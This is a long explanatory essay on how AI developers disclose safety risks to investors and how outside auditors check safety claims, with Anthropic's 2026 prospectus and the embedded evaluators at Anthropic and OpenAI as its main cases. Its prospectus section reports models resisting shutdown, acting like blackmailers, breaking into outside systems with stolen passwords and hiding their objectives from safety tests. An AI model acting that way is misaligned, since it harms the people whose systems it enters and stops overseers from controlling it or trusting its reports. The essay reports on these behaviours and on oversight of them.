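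The U.S. Supreme Court agreed to hear Facebook's appeal, then dismissed it in November 2024, two weeks after oral argument, without deciding the question. The Ninth Circuit's ruling therefore still applies in California, where several frontier developers are based, but courts elsewhere can rule differently. The ruling allowed the suit to continue but did not find that Facebook had committed fraud.

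Facebook's first argument has some merit for routine risks. Readers don't take "employees may fall for fraudulent emails" to mean that none ever has, and listing every past instance of every risk would make a company's filing even longer. But the word "could" becomes more misleading as the event becomes more serious and unusual, because readers would not assume that a leak affecting millions of people had already happened.

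A company can make the same mistake by leaving old risk factors unchanged. In 2018 Google discovered that a fault in its social network, Google+, had exposed users' private data for about three years. Its parent company, Alphabet, then told investors in a quarterly report that its risk factors had not materially changed. The Ninth Circuit allowed a shareholder suit to go ahead in 2021, and Alphabet settled it for $350 million in 2024.

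An AI developer could easily describe a failure as a mere possibility after it has happened, without anyone intending to lie. Suppose its lawyers write in February that "our safeguards may fail". In June its engineers discover that a filter has been off for months, as Anthropic's was for contractors, but nobody tells the lawyers. One precaution is to review each draft with the safety team and ask, at every "may" or "could", whether the event has already happened. If it has, and it matters, the company should disclose it in the filing.

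### Claiming too much

Companies also mislead investors by exaggerating what their AI can do, which regulators call "AI washing". In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid a combined $400,000 to settle SEC charges that they had made false claims about their use of AI. In January 2025 the SEC settled with Presto Automation, a listed company that sold AI for taking drive-through orders. Presto had said its system removed the need for human order-taking, when people were still helping with most orders.

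The largest of these frauds, by money involved, took place at a private company. In April 2025 the SEC and federal prosecutors charged the founder of Nate, a shopping app, with raising more than $42 million by claiming that AI completed purchases that contract workers mostly made by hand. Private developers can't legally lie to the investors who buy their shares either. *AI Legal Risk Disclosure, SEC Scrutiny, and Legal Proceedings* (Morrison, 2026) notes that AI is also among the SEC's examination priorities for 2026.

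These cases concern what products could do, but the law against material falsehoods also applies to claims about safety. A developer that tells investors its filters stop dangerous requests, when its own tests show that many get through, runs the same legal risk as Presto. Exaggerating a danger can also mislead investors, because a model that might help someone build a weapon sounds very capable. Investors should ask for the measurements behind both kinds of claim.

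### One risk factor, rewritten

Suppose Tarn Labs, the invented developer, is preparing an annual report, and its lawyers submit this draft:

> **Third parties may use our AI models for harmful purposes.** We have safeguards that we believe are appropriate, but they may not work in all circumstances. Misuse could harm our reputation, expose us to liability and materially adversely affect our business.

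A developer that has never had a serious incident could publish this paragraph, and so could one that has an incident every week. Tarn's safety and finance teams can replace it with something more useful:

> **Someone may use Tarn-4 to make a biological weapon.** We sell Tarn-4 with filters that block almost all biology questions. From 3 to 21 June 2026, a reseller ran it without them, and about 40,000 people had access to the unfiltered model. A customer told us. We reviewed the biology conversations from those 19 days and reported two to the authorities. We now check every reseller's filters daily. In September, testers we hired attacked the filters 3,000 times and never got through. On that evidence, as many as 0.1% of attempts might still succeed, and more if attackers share a working method. The filters would not stop anyone who stole the model. The filters cost us about $40 million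 a year in lost sales to drug companies. If we had to withdraw Tarn-4, we would lose about $300 million of revenue a month. After an attack that killed people, legal claims could exceed the value of our company, and our insurance would pay at most $50 million.

The new heading names the event. Disclosing the June incident avoids Facebook's mistake by showing investors that the filters have already failed once. "A customer told us" shows that the company's own monitoring missed the fault for 19 days, though it is probably the sentence that Tarn's lawyers would most like to cut. If Tarn had no incident to report, it could say so and explain how it would find out about one.

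Including the 0.1% figure helps avoid the opposite mistake, claiming too much. The paragraph also distinguishes three costs: one Tarn is already paying, one it could estimate from current sales, and one it can't put a useful figure on. Because Item 105 follows single materiality, Tarn does not have to estimate the harm to the public.

The lawyers' draft scores zero on Hope and colleagues' measure, while the new version has six dates, percentages and sums of money in about 160 words. The measure doesn't count some of the most useful details, including the number of attacks and the customer who noticed the fault, and a company could raise its score by adding irrelevant dates. It is a reasonable way to detect vagueness, but a high score doesn't mean a risk factor is good.

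The new version is about three times as long as the draft, but the whole section doesn't have to triple in length. Forty risk factors this long would take about 13 pages at 500 words a page, short enough that the SEC wouldn't require a summary. Tarn would have to cut its generic warnings to make room.

### Whether candour invites lawsuits

A lawyer could reasonably object that the rewritten paragraph gives Tarn's opponents a date, a failure and an admission that the company did not notice it. Victims of a later attack could quote it to show that Tarn knew its resellers' filters might be off. The 1995 protection for forecasts would not help, because it does not cover statements about the past or claims for injury. Precise figures also go out of date, so a success rate accurate in September could mislead investors by March.

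These drawbacks are real, but vagueness carries risks too. Facebook and Alphabet together paid $450 million in the settlements described above, which arose from what they had left out. If victims of a later attack sue Tarn, the court can usually order the company to hand over its records of the June incident anyway. The victims' lawyers could then compare those records with a filing that said the safeguards "may not be effective". Courts have also refused to treat boilerplate as a meaningful caution, so the draft from Tarn's lawyers might not protect its forecasts either.

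Nelson and Pritchard (2014), in *Carrot or Stick?*, compared companies' risk factors before and after the SEC made them compulsory in annual reports. While they were voluntary, the companies at greatest risk of lawsuits disclosed more risks, revised the wording more from year to year and wrote more readably than others did. This doesn't prove that clear writing prevented any suits, but those companies apparently thought it helped.

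The objection is therefore weak for a serious incident that investors would want to know about, because leaving it out is also dangerous. It is stronger for minor faults, which the law does not require Tarn to disclose and which would make the important ones harder to find. Secrecy is a better reason to withhold some details. Tarn should not explain how to get past its filters or reveal how it builds its models, but it can usually describe an incident and its cost without doing either.

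Tarn can reduce the remaining legal risk by dating every figure, stating how it measured each one and not promising that a safeguard will always work. Before Tarn files the report, someone who knows the records should check each factual sentence against them. If the facts change materially during the year, Tarn should correct the paragraph in its next quarterly report, where investors are more likely to notice the change.

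## What Anthropic's prospectus told investors about safety

Tarn had only one danger to describe, but Anthropic had to describe all of its own when it filed a registration statement on 26 October 2026 to sell shares to the public. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the risk factors fill 93 of the prospectus's 335 pages. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) puts them at about 69,800 words, nearly five hours' reading at 240 words a minute.

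Mills compares this with 15,600 words for Meta and 50,400 for Quantinuum, which makes quantum computers. Meta went public in 2012, as Facebook, when such sections were generally shorter. Length is a poor guide to how dangerous a company's products are, since Quantinuum's section is more than two-thirds as long as Anthropic's and few people think quantum computers could wipe out humanity.

### Warnings about what might happen

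In September, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) raised the question of how lawyers would word a warning that a company might end civilisation. Anthropic's prospectus says "Concerns have been raised", both inside the company and by outsiders such as researchers and regulators, that advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" if companies build and run it without appropriate safeguards. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) prints the sentence in full. It gives no probability and doesn't make clear whether Anthropic as a company shares the concern.

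Some of Anthropic's leaders have been much more direct. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, the chief executive, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%. An article on The State of AI quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, as writing in September that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He estimated the chance at above 10% within the decade.

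A 10% chance over ten years is about 1% a year, which looks material under the *Basic* test when the company's whole value is at stake. Anthropic could fairly reply that these are personal guesses made without an agreed method, and that investors could already read them in the press. Still, the prospectus could have given the range of its leaders' estimates and their reasons in one more sentence.

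Anthropic warned more plainly that AI systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention". This could happen because their aims differ from people's, someone specified an objective badly, or the systems try to preserve themselves. The company is especially exposed because its models do a growing share of its coding and research, including safety research. A misaligned model could undermine that work or introduce weaknesses into the training of its successors. *Anthropic's IPO statement* (Carpenter, 2026) quotes a related warning that a flaw in one generation of models could pass to the next and compound in ways that are hard to detect.

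Nolan also reports Anthropic's admission that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, so its ability to measure how well aligned they are "may decline". This matters to anyone who relies on Anthropic's risk reports, because the company's August rating of misalignment risk depended partly on the claim that its models were unlikely to be good at hiding what they do.

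### What had already happened

Anthropic mostly avoided Facebook's mistake of describing a failure that had already happened as only a possibility. Its prospectus told investors that its safeguards "have been and may in the future again be circumvented", and that its most capable models have shown abilities that could meaningfully help someone make chemical or biological weapons. It also said that AI models, including Anthropic's own, have behaved in ways that resemble blackmail and have tried to resist being shut down.

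The most detailed disclosure is about four models that gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. In one case, according to Mills, a model found a password, used it to gain administrator access, collected more passwords, changed system settings and reached an individual's personal information. Anthropic said it found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks or trying to evade oversight.

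Anthropic also disclosed that customers who broke its policies or terms of service provided 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026). Revenue for those months was about $33.2 billion, so these customers paid between $1.7 billion and $2.3 billion. Some outside experts think much of this came from distillation, in which someone queries a model an enormous number of times to train another one. If they are right, the figure mainly reflects copying, and an investor worried about weapons or cyberattacks would need a breakdown by type of violation.

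Anthropic also warns in the prospectus that its views on safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*). The prospectus does not name President Trump, but it lists several disputes with the federal government. The best known began when Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, a divided appeals panel upheld the label in September, and the company has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case.

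Anthropic's warning that opponents may quote its own statements in court is realistic, since victims of a serious accident could cite Hubinger to show that the company knew of the danger. This legal risk may help explain why the sentence about extinction is much more guarded than what Anthropic's staff say in public.

### One paragraph in three versions

The most important safety disclosure came after the first filing, in a paragraph on how fast AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares the paragraph's three versions.

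On 26 October, Anthropic warned that it "may not identify a significant acceleration" in its development until after it had occurred. Its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated 2 November, added that it had "in the past not identified" one until afterwards. The October wording seems to have repeated Facebook's mistake on a small scale, though Anthropic corrected it before selling any shares. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) explains that a first amendment usually either answers comments from SEC staff or updates the accounts, and that this one updated the accounts. The SEC normally publishes its staff's comments no sooner than 20 business days after a registration takes effect, so investors may learn from mid-December whether the staff asked for the new wording.

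In the November amendment, Anthropic also said it "may imminently meet" its safety framework's automated-research threshold, which concerns a doubling in the pace of AI progress. In a second amendment eight days later, it said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Anthropic also deleted a sentence saying it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

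By 12 November, Zinner had found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. The company had apparently told the public about one of its four safety thresholds by editing a paragraph in a section of about 70,000 words, nine days before its shares began trading. *Lazy Prices* found that investors often missed this kind of edit.

Investors who did notice could check only part of the decision. The safety framework lets Anthropic count a doubling it expects as well as one it has observed. This is sensible, because benchmark results arrive after the research that produced them, and a company that waits for them may act too late. But a forecast is harder to verify. Anthropic didn't say which future models it meant, how much faster it expected progress to become, or when. METR saw more of the evidence but could not publish the forecasts, because Anthropic redacted them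 to avoid helping other developers. A day before the second amendment, Anthropic concluded in its document on its newest model, Mythos 5.2, that the model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". That conclusion can be consistent with the forecast, which concerns the expected pace of research rather than a single model.

Outside evidence suggests that the call was at least close. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and believed that much of the speed-up came from AI itself (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). METR also calculated a speed-up of 1.97 times from figures in the private version of the August risk report. Even so, most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the company had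 not crossed the threshold by mid-July.

This speed-up is also central to how Anthropic plans to make money. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the core business plan as using AI to build better AI, and notes that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if that plan fails. Investors are therefore funding the same acceleration that Anthropic warns in its risk factors may outpace its safeguards.

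### What an investor could check

The table puts the statements with a number, a date or a named event first.

| What Anthropic told investors | Number, date or event | What an investor could do |
|---|---|---|
| Models broke into outside systems during tests | Four models, with one break-in described in detail | Ask how the four models match the three incidents in Anthropic's earlier account, and who noticed each one |
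| Customers who broke its rules brought in revenue | 5% to 7% over nine months | Ask for a breakdown by type of violation, and see whether later reports repeat the figure |
| It has met its automated-research threshold | A decision disclosed on 10 November | Read METR's reviews and compare them with the next risk report |
| It is in dispute with the US government | Named cases and inquiries | Follow the court records |
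| People have got past its safeguards | Past failures, but no count | Ask how many serious attacks succeeded and how many harmless requests the filters refused |
| Models have behaved in ways resembling blackmail | A kind of event, but no count | Look for the behaviour in Anthropic's published tests |
| AI could pose existential risks | None | Ask for the leaders' estimates and their reasons |
| AI systems could do harm without human direction | None | Read the misalignment section of the latest risk report |
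| Insurers may be unable to cover a catastrophe | None | Ask how much cover the company has |
| Its own warnings may count against it in court | None | Search for lawsuits that quote them |

Anthropic described several past failures in specific terms but gave no figures for the worst things that could go wrong. The same prospectus, as amended, lists $895.4 billion in purchase commitments and leases. Some of this difference is unavoidable, because an accountant can't add up future catastrophes the way they can signed contracts. But Anthropic could have counted successful attacks on its filters or stated the limit of its insurance.

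### Candour, boilerplate or marketing

Mills calls the prospectus "an unusually candid warning". The passages on past incidents and the admission that Anthropic may be losing its ability to measure alignment support that view. But the company also had a legal reason to be open, because after the Facebook ruling, presenting the break-ins as hypothetical would have exposed it to a lawsuit.

Others see mainly legal padding. Mowshowitz describes such filings as "mostly repetitious boilerplate" but insists that some parts matter. Carpenter counted 135 uses of "harm" or "harmful" and complains of euphemism. For example, after warning about flaws that compound from one model to the next, Anthropic concludes that its ability to deploy useful models "could be adversely affected". This sounds absurdly mild, but single materiality encourages such wording.

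The risk factors don't commit Anthropic to any safety measure. Mowshowitz reads the filing as saying that the company will host outside evaluators but will not slow down unless the whole industry does. Anthropic is still answerable for the filing's accuracy, so a disclosed incident is more useful to an investor than a general statement of good intentions.

Mowshowitz's main complaint is that Anthropic played the danger down. In his view, the company wanted to claim a great mission while sounding as normal as possible, so it mentioned existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and understated how much it would pay for safety. The complaint fits the sentence about extinction very well, but it fits the passages on autonomous systems less well because Anthropic states that risk directly. Later events partly supported the point about costs, since Anthropic paused releases of new advanced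 models less than two weeks after its shares started trading.

Others suspect that Anthropic exaggerates the danger because a frightening product sounds powerful. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* quotes a letter in which the British politician Darren Jones noted claims of "marketing hype" before AI companies go public. The prospectus offers some support for this suspicion. In a letter to shareholders, the founders say they started Anthropic largely to help the world gain AI's benefits and avoid its dangers, and Ortutay observes that this combination is in some ways the company's main selling point.

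However, marketing doesn't explain why Anthropic would tell investors about stolen passwords, rule-breaking customers or harm too large to insure. The State of AI argues that Anthropic used to be able to discuss existential risk with unusually few consequences, and that a securities filing changes this because the company's officers and directors have to sign it. If the warnings were only advertising, Anthropic had a good reason to drop them from the filing. It kept them but softened the wording, which looks more like concern about lawsuits than an attempt to frighten people into buying.

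### A second statement for everyone else

Chakravorti's proposed Public Risk Statement addresses a different complaint, that the prospectus treats harm to other people only as a possible cost to Anthropic. Chakravorti notes that the prospectus mentions overreliance on AI once and never mentions the loss of human skills. The statement would describe who checks the AI's work and whether those people have the time, records and authority to overrule it. An auditor could test claims like these, so the proposal is more practical than requiring Anthropic to add up all its effects on society.

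The criticism is a little too sweeping, since Anthropic did warn that AI could concentrate wealth and power and harm society. But the company has a particular reason to measure such harms as well as warn about them. The cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which must balance its shareholders' financial interests against those of the people its conduct affects. Delaware law requires such a company to report on this at least every two years, though only to its shareholders. Chakravorti says Anthropic's disclosures on the subject so far describe effort rather than results.

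Anthropic could publish that report and include the results. Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026) points out that investors can choose whether to accept the risk in return for a possible gain, while nobody asked the rest of the public. A serious weakness of a voluntary statement, however, is that the public could not sue over its errors as easily as shareholders can over those in a prospectus.

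### SpaceX and OpenAI

SpaceX is the closest comparison among listed companies because it owns the AI developer xAI, as Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) notes. Ortutay counts 38 pages of risk factors in a SpaceX prospectus of more than 250 pages. That is at most 15% of the document, compared with 28% of Anthropic's, and SpaceX also had to cover rockets and satellites, so it probably had less room for AI safety. Page counts don't measure how well it used that room.

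Anthropic's safety also matters to SpaceX's shareholders. Anthropic expects to pay SpaceX up to $120.5 billion for computing through 2029, and either side can cancel with 90 days' notice. If a safety failure took Anthropic's models off the market, SpaceX could lose one of its largest customers. Its investors should look for risk factors about Anthropic as well as xAI.

According to Allmind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, OpenAI said on 8 June that it had confidentially submitted a registration statement and that a share sale "may be a while". Outsiders have nothing to compare while the draft is confidential. SEC rules require a company to make its filing public at least 15 days before it starts presenting the offering to investors. Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold exactly 15 days after warning that it might miss an acceleration, so readers of OpenAI's first public version should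 also read every amendment.

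## Having safety claims audited

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that AI had not yet doubled the pace of its research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a best estimate of slightly under two times. Anthropic suspected that this was an overestimate, but thought the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR, which read both versions, suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public wording was accurate, but only readers of the private version could see how close the estimate was to a doubling.

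As Brundage and colleagues use the term, an auditor is a third party who checks whether a developer's safety claims are true and judges its practices against a standard, with deep access to non-public information. Testing a released model doesn't count as an audit by itself, and neither does scoring a company from its public documents.

Audits can also help developers improve their systems. British and American government testers have found problems that developers fixed before release. And a bank, a hospital and a cloud provider can all rely on one good audit instead of each needing its own AI experts.

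### An audit from start to finish

Suppose Tarn Labs, the fictional developer, wants to tell its largest customer that "Tarn-4's filters stop nearly all dangerous biology requests, wherever anyone uses the model". It asks an auditor to check the claim.

They begin with the scope, which is the model, the period and the parts of the company that the audit covers. Narrowing the scope is the easiest way to get a good result. Until recently, outside evaluators often saw only the finished model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing at that stage could not have caught the incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, because the trouble arose much earlier in development. Tarn's claim contains the word "wherever", so the auditor has to look at resellers, contractors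 and Tarn's own staff as well as the public product.

Next they need a standard, because "nearly all" could mean 90% or 99.99%. AI auditors have no rulebook like the one financial auditors use, so they rely on the developer's own safety framework, the law and whatever counts as good practice. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to set their own measures when the company's are weak. Tarn and its auditor settle on two tests. Fewer than one in 1,000 dangerous requests may get through the filters, and there must be no way to reach the model that bypasses them.

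How much of this the auditor can check depends on its access. For a review in October 2025, METR received internal Anthropic documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. According to METR, its updated review of the February 2026 risk report drew on five passages missing from the public version, a draft of Anthropic's internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. That is enough to find flaws in an argument, but a company that picks the documents can leave out an awkward one. Tarn's auditor therefore also asks for the raw request logs, a list of every place the model runs, and the right to choose whom to interview.

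In the testing stage, the auditor repeats some of Tarn's tests, adds others and traces a sample of Tarn's figures back to the original records. The auditor should run some of its attacks from ordinary customer accounts that Tarn can't identify as the auditor's, because Tarn could otherwise apply stricter filters to those accounts.

The auditor then reports each finding with the evidence for it, how serious it is and how confident the auditor is in it. The report distinguishes between claims found to be true, claims found to be false and claims the auditor could not settle. Readers have reason to be suspicious of an auditor who never reports the third result.

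Tarn sees the draft and can correct factual errors, but it shouldn't be able to negotiate the conclusions. METR handled this well in its review of the February report. Anthropic planned to revise the report in response, so METR (2026) published both its original review and an updated one, with an appendix on the differences that lets readers see what the company's reply changed.

Brundage and colleagues propose giving the full audit report to the board and executives, and sometimes to regulators. Outsiders would get a shorter or redacted version that still states the scope, the level of confidence, the conclusions and the reasons for them.

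Finally, the findings should expire. Brundage and colleagues want each one to list the conditions under which it holds, and to lapse automatically when those conditions end. Tarn's findings might lapse after 90 days, or sooner if Tarn changes the filters, retrains the model or signs a new reseller. Governance changes more slowly, so an annual review may be enough for it, with automated checks on the parts that change every week.

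### The four assurance levels

Two auditors can examine the same claim and deserve very different amounts of trust. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which differ mainly in how much the auditor has to take the company's word for.

| Level | What the auditor sees | What it takes on trust | What it can conclude | Feasible in 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A particular AI system and limited inside information | Much of what the company says about how it built and runs the system | How that system behaved under test | Yes. It matched the best existing practice in January. |
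| AAL-2 | More internal records, staff interviews and the way the company makes decisions | That the records are genuine and largely complete | Whether the company as a whole handles its main risks as it claims | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | The full range of relevant systems and processes, mostly checked directly | That no elaborate deception defeated the checks | The same, with much more confidence and fewer missed errors | No |
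| AAL-4 | Enough direct evidence to test the company's honesty too | Almost nothing that matters | That the company has not deceived the auditor in any important way | No |

Kahn's article on Brundage's nonprofit describes the top level of auditing as "treaty grade", good enough for rival governments to rely on. An auditor at that level would have to know, for example, that the company has no undeclared data centre and no second set of records. Nobody can yet confirm that without seeing nearly everything the company does, so Brundage and colleagues ask for research and trial audits before anyone requires this level.

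Tarn's claim about its filters shows the difference between the two feasible levels. The AAL-1 auditor spends three weeks trying to get dangerous requests past Tarn-4's filters, and all 3,000 attempts fail. It reports that at most about 0.1% of dangerous requests should get through if real attackers resemble its testers. It also reports that it relied on Tarn's statement that every user's requests pass through the filters. The work is honest and competent, but it supports only the claim that the filters block dangerous requests, not the claim that they cover every user.

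The AAL-2 auditor runs the same attacks but doesn't accept the statement. Tarn has listed 14 places where the model runs. The auditor compares the list with the company's computing bills and finds a fifteenth, a platform where contractors rate the model's answers, which carries 2% of all requests and has no filters. If dangerous requests are spread like the others, the share that could get through is:

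(98% × 0.1%) + (2% × 100%) ≈ 2.1%

That is 21 times the first auditor's figure, and almost all of it comes from a platform that the first auditor never saw. The second auditor reports that the claim is false. But the second auditor would also have missed the platform if Tarn had kept it off the bills that Tarn handed over. The two higher levels are meant to catch that kind of deception.

The higher level costs more, and a customer that uses Tarn-4 to summarise meeting notes may not need it. But anyone who receives an audit report should look for the list of what the auditor accepted without checking, because it is often more informative than the conclusion.

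### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's Dario Amodei compared the idea to the way some regulators station supervisors inside banks.

Starting on 15 October, Anthropic gave six people from METR company equipment, desks, and almost the same access to internal tools and systems as its own risk assessment team has, according to *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026). Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) notes that the company can require METR to redact some sensitive findings. The arrangement goes well beyond the outside reviews that Anthropic's safety framework requires.

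OpenAI followed on 16 November, when OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations. Their tasks are much narrower.

| Evaluator | What it examines | Limits on what it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic's risk assessments | Anthropic has no veto but can require some redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to undermine their developer's control, and whether OpenAI would notice | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential material, but not just because a finding is unfavourable; what employees say needs confirmation |
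| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a second assessment, of its monitoring, is tentatively agreed | OpenAI can request redactions and delays |
| Transluce at OpenAI | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests detect deception and similar behaviour | OpenAI can request redactions; no results on models that only OpenAI uses |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models, to monitor and debug training | Mainly reports to OpenAI's researchers, and will publish some findings |

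Apollo's pilot has the clearest design. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes how a team of six will spend four months at OpenAI testing four claims: that training did not reward models for subversion, that strong tests do not provoke subversion, that models have not attempted it inside the company, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. Each claim could turn out to be false, so readers will be able to tell whether OpenAI passed.

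The terms for using what employees say are less reassuring, because Apollo can't publish anything it learns in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's explanation that if OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. That helps, but if an engineer told Apollo about a hidden problem, the public could still learn only that OpenAI hadn't confirmed something.

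Apollo's access to people is limited too. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts the evaluators, the evaluators have to involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantial. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, says in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read Slack, OpenAI's internal messaging system. OpenAI replied that there are no standards for this kind of work yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees.

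Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the pilot's terms in unusual detail. Transluce's staff will have six weeks, starting in early December, with access to a handful of models and their unedited reasoning and permission to read selected internal tests. OpenAI approves the individual evaluators and decides on any request for more access. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's, and it will report what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

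The ban on publishing results about internal models is the most serious restriction in that agreement. A developer may keep its most capable model internal for months before releasing it, and without published results, outsiders have no way to learn about it. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted findings, and Transluce can also take disputes to it. Investors can't read the findings, but they can ask the committee what it did in response.

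OpenAI can also ask evaluators to delay publication. A short delay makes sense when a report describes a weakness that attackers could use before OpenAI fixes it. But even a two-month delay could keep a finding unpublished until after a model's release or a sale of shares, so investors should ask what the maximum delay is.

Even when a company can't veto an audit, readers may not see much of the evidence. Anthropic heavily redacted the November assessment of its research speed, so METR added a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, as every evaluator should.

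None of these arrangements fits neatly on the scale of assurance levels. METR's access at Anthropic looks like AAL-2, since it covers internal records, systems and staff. But an AAL-2 audit judges the company as a whole, and METR's published reviews have covered one danger at a time. Apollo's pilot is probably between AAL-1 and AAL-2, and Transluce's is closer to AAL-1. The main readers of Goodfire's work are OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks it looks like contract work, so customers and investors shouldn't count it as an audit, however useful it is to OpenAI.

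Mowshowitz welcomes OpenAI's choice of partners, because the company invited them voluntarily, but concludes that the programme falls short of what OpenAI's chief executive promised. The published terms support both judgments.

### When the audited company pays

An auditor has an incentive to report favorably on a client that can replace it. Anthropic acknowledged this problem in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), which says evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Yet Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that a month before that update, Anthropic agreed to pay Accenture, a consulting firm, to evaluate it, while saying that pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this kind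 of work, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026).

Accenture also makes money by helping businesses adopt AI. In December 2025 it set up a joint business group with Anthropic to bring Claude, Anthropic's model, to large companies. A bad finding about Claude would make one of Accenture's own products harder to sell. Arthur Andersen had a similar conflict as both auditor and adviser to Enron. Nothing suggests that Accenture will soften its findings, but investors couldn't easily tell if it did.

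The best evidence on how to fix this comes from factories. Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required its most polluting plants to hire private auditors, who measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Each plant used to choose and pay its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, 2013) describes a two-year trial in which the researchers and the regulator tested a different system. The researchers randomly assigned 233 of the 473 plants in the trial to new rules and left the others under the old ones.

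The new rules made four changes:

- Plants no longer chose their auditors, who got their assignments at random.
- A central fund paid each auditor a fixed fee, so the plant had no control over the money.
- Independent engineers returned to a random 20% of sites soon after the auditor and repeated the measurements. The researchers called these visits back-checks.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings agreed with the back-checks.

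The old system was nearly useless. Auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the legal limit for particulates (fine dust from chimneys), but independent measurements put the true figure at 59%. Many of the auditors' readings were just under the limit, which favored the plants. Out of 100 plants, these auditors would have passed 93, of which at most 41 could have been within the limit. A plant with a clean report therefore had at most a 44% chance of complying, compared with 41% for a plant chosen at random.

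Under the new rules, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the limit. Auditors who worked under both sets of rules at the same time were also more truthful under the new ones, so the improvement didn't come only from replacing dishonest auditors. The plants' emissions also fell by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, which is modest compared with the differences between plants, and the worst polluters made the largest cuts.

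The trial can't show which change did the most good because the researchers introduced them together. A developer that copied only the central fund might get a much smaller effect. Gujarat also had advantages that AI lacks, including a legal limit, an instrument that measures emissions directly and a regulator that could shut plants down. Plants probably cleaned up because they expected the regulator to act on accurate readings. An accurate audit of an AI developer may change less if nobody can act on it.

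Some of the rules could carry over. Developers could pay into a fund in proportion to their revenue, and a body they don't control could hire the auditors. Random assignment is harder, because perhaps only a handful of organisations could assess a frontier developer well, and some of them have conflicts of interest with particular companies. That body could choose at random among those that qualify. Back-checks look easiest to adopt. A second team could repeat a random fifth of the first team's tests, provided the developer keeps an exact copy of the model and its filters. Without that copy, a different result might only mean that the model had changed.

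After Enron, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act took another approach. It let companies keep paying their auditors but barred the auditors from selling them most kinds of consulting. It also made independent directors responsible for hiring auditors, instead of the managers whose figures the auditors check, and required the lead partner on each audit to be replaced after five years. Brundage and colleagues would add a nonprofit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that inspects accounting firms. They also want auditors to disclose their financial ties and to wait before taking jobs at companies they have audited. OpenAI's protocols already cover conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods.

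A developer could adopt the consulting ban immediately, and it would change Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture more than the other reforms would. Regular rotation will have to wait until there are more auditors. Inspecting the auditors is worthwhile, but inspection results for the big accounting firms are hard to interpret, which suggests that inspections won't settle whether safety auditors do good work.

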